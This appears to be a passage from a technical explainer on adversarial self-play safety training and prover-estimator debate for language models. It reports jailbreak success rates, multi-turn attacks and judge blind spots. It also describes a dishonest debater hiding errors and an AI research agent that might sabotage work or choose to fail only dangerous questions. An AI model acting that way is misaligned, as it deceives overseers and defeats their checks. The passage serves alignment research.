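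The evidence that the attacker needs to keep learning is mixed. In AdvGame, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the defender was 8.5% when the attacker kept learning and 16.6% when it learned only the required format. For Self-RedTeam's 14-billion-parameter model, the rate was 37.2% with a learning attacker and 50.5% with a fixed set of attacks. But in MAGIC, freezing the attacker lowered the rate from 19.8% to 12.7%. Freezing it also made the defender refuse more benign requests, so the adaptive attacker mainly improved the balance between safety and usefulness. Training MAGIC's defender on plain harmful requests with no attacker also gave a rate of 12.7%, but that defender answered only 49.6% of the suspicious-looking benign requests.

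Adaptive defenders kept Self-RedTeam's attackers from becoming repetitive. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks.

AdvGame generates its training examples with a moving average of each network's past weights. Without the moving average, the WildJailbreak success rate rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. This was one of the largest effects, and it was unrelated to the choice of equilibrium. No theorem in the paper covers the moving average for neural networks.

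### How far are these defenders from equilibrium?

Near the end of training, Self-RedTeam's defender gave harmless answers to almost all of its own attacker's prompts. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training had moved towards the safe region their theorem describes. But between 21% and 54% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests still worked against the five trained models. Liu and colleagues ran these tests at temperature 0, where a model gives essentially the same answer to a prompt every time. In the theorem's game, one such failure puts the duality gap at 1 or more, so the trained defenders are not close to equilibrium.

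Wen and colleagues let attackers and defenders from different stages of MAGIC's training play each other on 320 harmful requests. The attackers found it increasingly hard to improve, and from this they conclude that the game gradually reached an equilibrium. This is weak evidence, because a different attacker may still succeed. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that MAGIC didn't train against, succeeded on 54.7% of harmful requests. Like the Go adversaries that beat KataGo, this result shows that a policy can do well against its training partner and still be easy to exploit.

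Attack success rates don't measure the gap, because they are averages over a chosen set of requests and exploitability depends on the single worst prompt. Self-RedTeam's 14-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate of 0.0% on one set of plain harmful requests and 37.2% on disguised ones. A low rate on every available benchmark would show that known attacks rarely work, which is useful to a developer, but wouldn't put an upper limit on exploitability.

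Attacks spread over several messages are harder still to stop. In X-Teaming, an attacker plans a conversation that approaches the harmful request through innocent-looking questions. Wen and colleagues counted the attack on a request as successful if any of ten plans worked, and by that measure MAGIC lowered the success rate only from 94.9% to 85.4%. They had extended the game to several messages by changing the attacker's instructions to let it react to the defender's earlier replies, but they gave it no extra supervised training for such conversations.

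"Safe" in all these theorems means safe according to the judge model. If the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a safe one, a defender can give that answer at an exact equilibrium. Training doesn't expose such mistakes, because the attacker gets no reward for eliciting a harmful answer that the judge misses, and so learns to try other attacks.

Liu and colleagues trained one model with Qwen3Guard as the judge, and the model also improved when WildGuard, a judge from a different developer, scored the tests. Adaptive attacks also succeeded less often when other judges scored them. So the defender didn't just learn one judge's quirks, though different judges may share blind spots.

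### Debate and obfuscated arguments

A judge model is even less reliable on questions whose answers are hard to check. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for such questions. One model gives an answer and supports it with smaller claims. An opposing model disputes one of them, and the first model supports that claim with still smaller ones. They continue until the disputed claim is simple enough for a human to check, so the human doesn't have to follow the whole argument.

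A dishonest debater can defeat this method by hiding an error where nobody can find it. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes, and a debater claims that it is prime. The debater splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test that the number isn't prime, so they know one of the ten claims must be false, but finding which one would require factoring the number. If the debater splits each chosen range into ten again, an opponent who picks at random has a one-in-100,000 chance of following the error through five rounds. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also appeared in experiments with human debaters.

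Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a game in which the opponent doesn't have to find the error. A prover answers the question, and an estimator gives a probability that the answer to the question is yes. The players then repeat these steps:

1. The prover states whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into smaller ones.
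2. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over which of the smaller claims are true.
3. The game compares the old probability with the one that the new distribution implies. The prover gains the difference if it named the right direction and loses it if it named the wrong one.
4. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims for the next round.

In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new distribution. Because the game is zero-sum, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

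In the example with primes, the estimator can give the main claim a probability of 0 and each of the ten smaller claims a probability of 0.9, which is consistent if it believes that exactly one of the ten is false. If the prover picks one of the ten at random and calls 0.9 too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of 0, so a dishonest prover can't profit from an error that it, like the estimator, can't locate.

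### What the debate theorem guarantees

The first of the main theorem's two parts covers an honest prover that can answer every smaller question correctly and whose argument is $\rho$-stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if changing each smaller claim with probability at most $\varepsilon$ changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. In a debate with $d$ rounds of decomposition, such a prover earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, regardless of the estimator's computing power.

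The second part covers every prover, honest or not. For each one, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta ,$$

where a smaller error $\eta$ requires a larger estimator. This part doesn't need the argument to be stable. An unstable argument can make a truthful prover lose, but it doesn't help a dishonest prover win. Stability therefore affects how useful the method is, and not whether the estimator can stop a false argument.

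Suppose five studies all support a drug, and the conclusion follows the majority. Three of them would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so $\rho$ is 5/3. If the conclusion needs all five to be right, one error is enough to change it, and $\rho$ is 5. The method is therefore a poor fit for long chains of exact reasoning, such as mathematical proofs, and better suited to conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence.

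An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version instead limits the change in each smaller claim's overall probability. Three researchers who found and fixed the error are now co-authors.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also state the result as an equilibrium theorem. In an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium where the prover commits first, the prover correctly answers more than a $1-5\varepsilon$ fraction of the questions. The prover has to commit first because the proof builds the estimator in response to a fixed prover. The theorem requires provability and stability on almost all questions.

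With $\rho=2$, $d=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the theorem guarantees correct answers to more than 95% of questions, but only if the players are within about 0.00016 of equilibrium and the prover has stable arguments that it can support for about 99.98% of questions. Nobody knows how to train neural networks to that accuracy in a game of this kind, or how to confirm that they have reached it.

The estimator's size is another obstacle. With five smaller claims per round, the bound on its size is about $1.7\times10^{14}$ times the length of the question, ignoring constants. In the theory, this counts as comparable to the prover's effort because the estimator can consult the prover at each step and the bound is polynomial in most quantities. But the bound grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims per round, so that number has to stay small.

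The proof also doesn't give a way to build the estimator. It starts with equal probabilities and adjusts them whenever the prover could tell them apart from the truth. A regret bound limits the number of adjustments, which shows that a fairly small estimator exists. But each adjustment uses the correct answers, which are unavailable for the questions that debate is meant to settle. A developer would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good one.

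Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can judge whether training has succeeded from the prover's average reward. This works only if the estimator is close to a best response, because a dishonest prover can also earn a high reward against a weak estimator.

### From a theorem to a safety case

A developer who wanted to rely on debate would need a larger argument, called a safety case, that a particular system is safe in a particular use. Buhl and co-authors (2025) sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate to be honest. The argument makes four claims:

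- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The agent doesn't become much less honest once it is in use.
- The company's use of the agent can tolerate some errors.

The prover-estimator theorem supports the second claim if its assumptions hold and the human judgements at the end of each debate are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors as an open problem, along with the possibility that debaters hide information in the smaller claims.

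The first claim is about learning, which Chen and co-authors (2023) study for games with exponentially many strategies. Even with roughly $10^{470}$ possible 100-token responses, multiplicative weights would need only about 43 million rounds to bring its average regret below 0.01. But it would have to update a probability for every response in each round. Chen and co-authors avoid this by assuming access to an oracle, a routine that solves an optimisation problem over the strategies. A language model could serve as the oracle in practice, but training doesn't guarantee that its answers are as good as the theory requires.

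The third claim needs evidence from deployment, because the theorem covers only questions drawn from the training distribution. Buhl and co-authors propose continuing the debate training during deployment.

The fourth claim depends on which questions the agent gets wrong. The theorem limits the average error rate and counts every question equally. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has raised the concern that a model might choose which questions to fail on, even if it rarely fails. Suppose the agent answers a million questions, and a mistake would be dangerous in only 1,000 of them. A 5% error rate allows 50,000 mistakes. If these are spread randomly across the questions, about 50 of them are dangerous. An agent that can recognise the dangerous questions could get all 1,000 wrong and still answer 99.9% of the million correctly.
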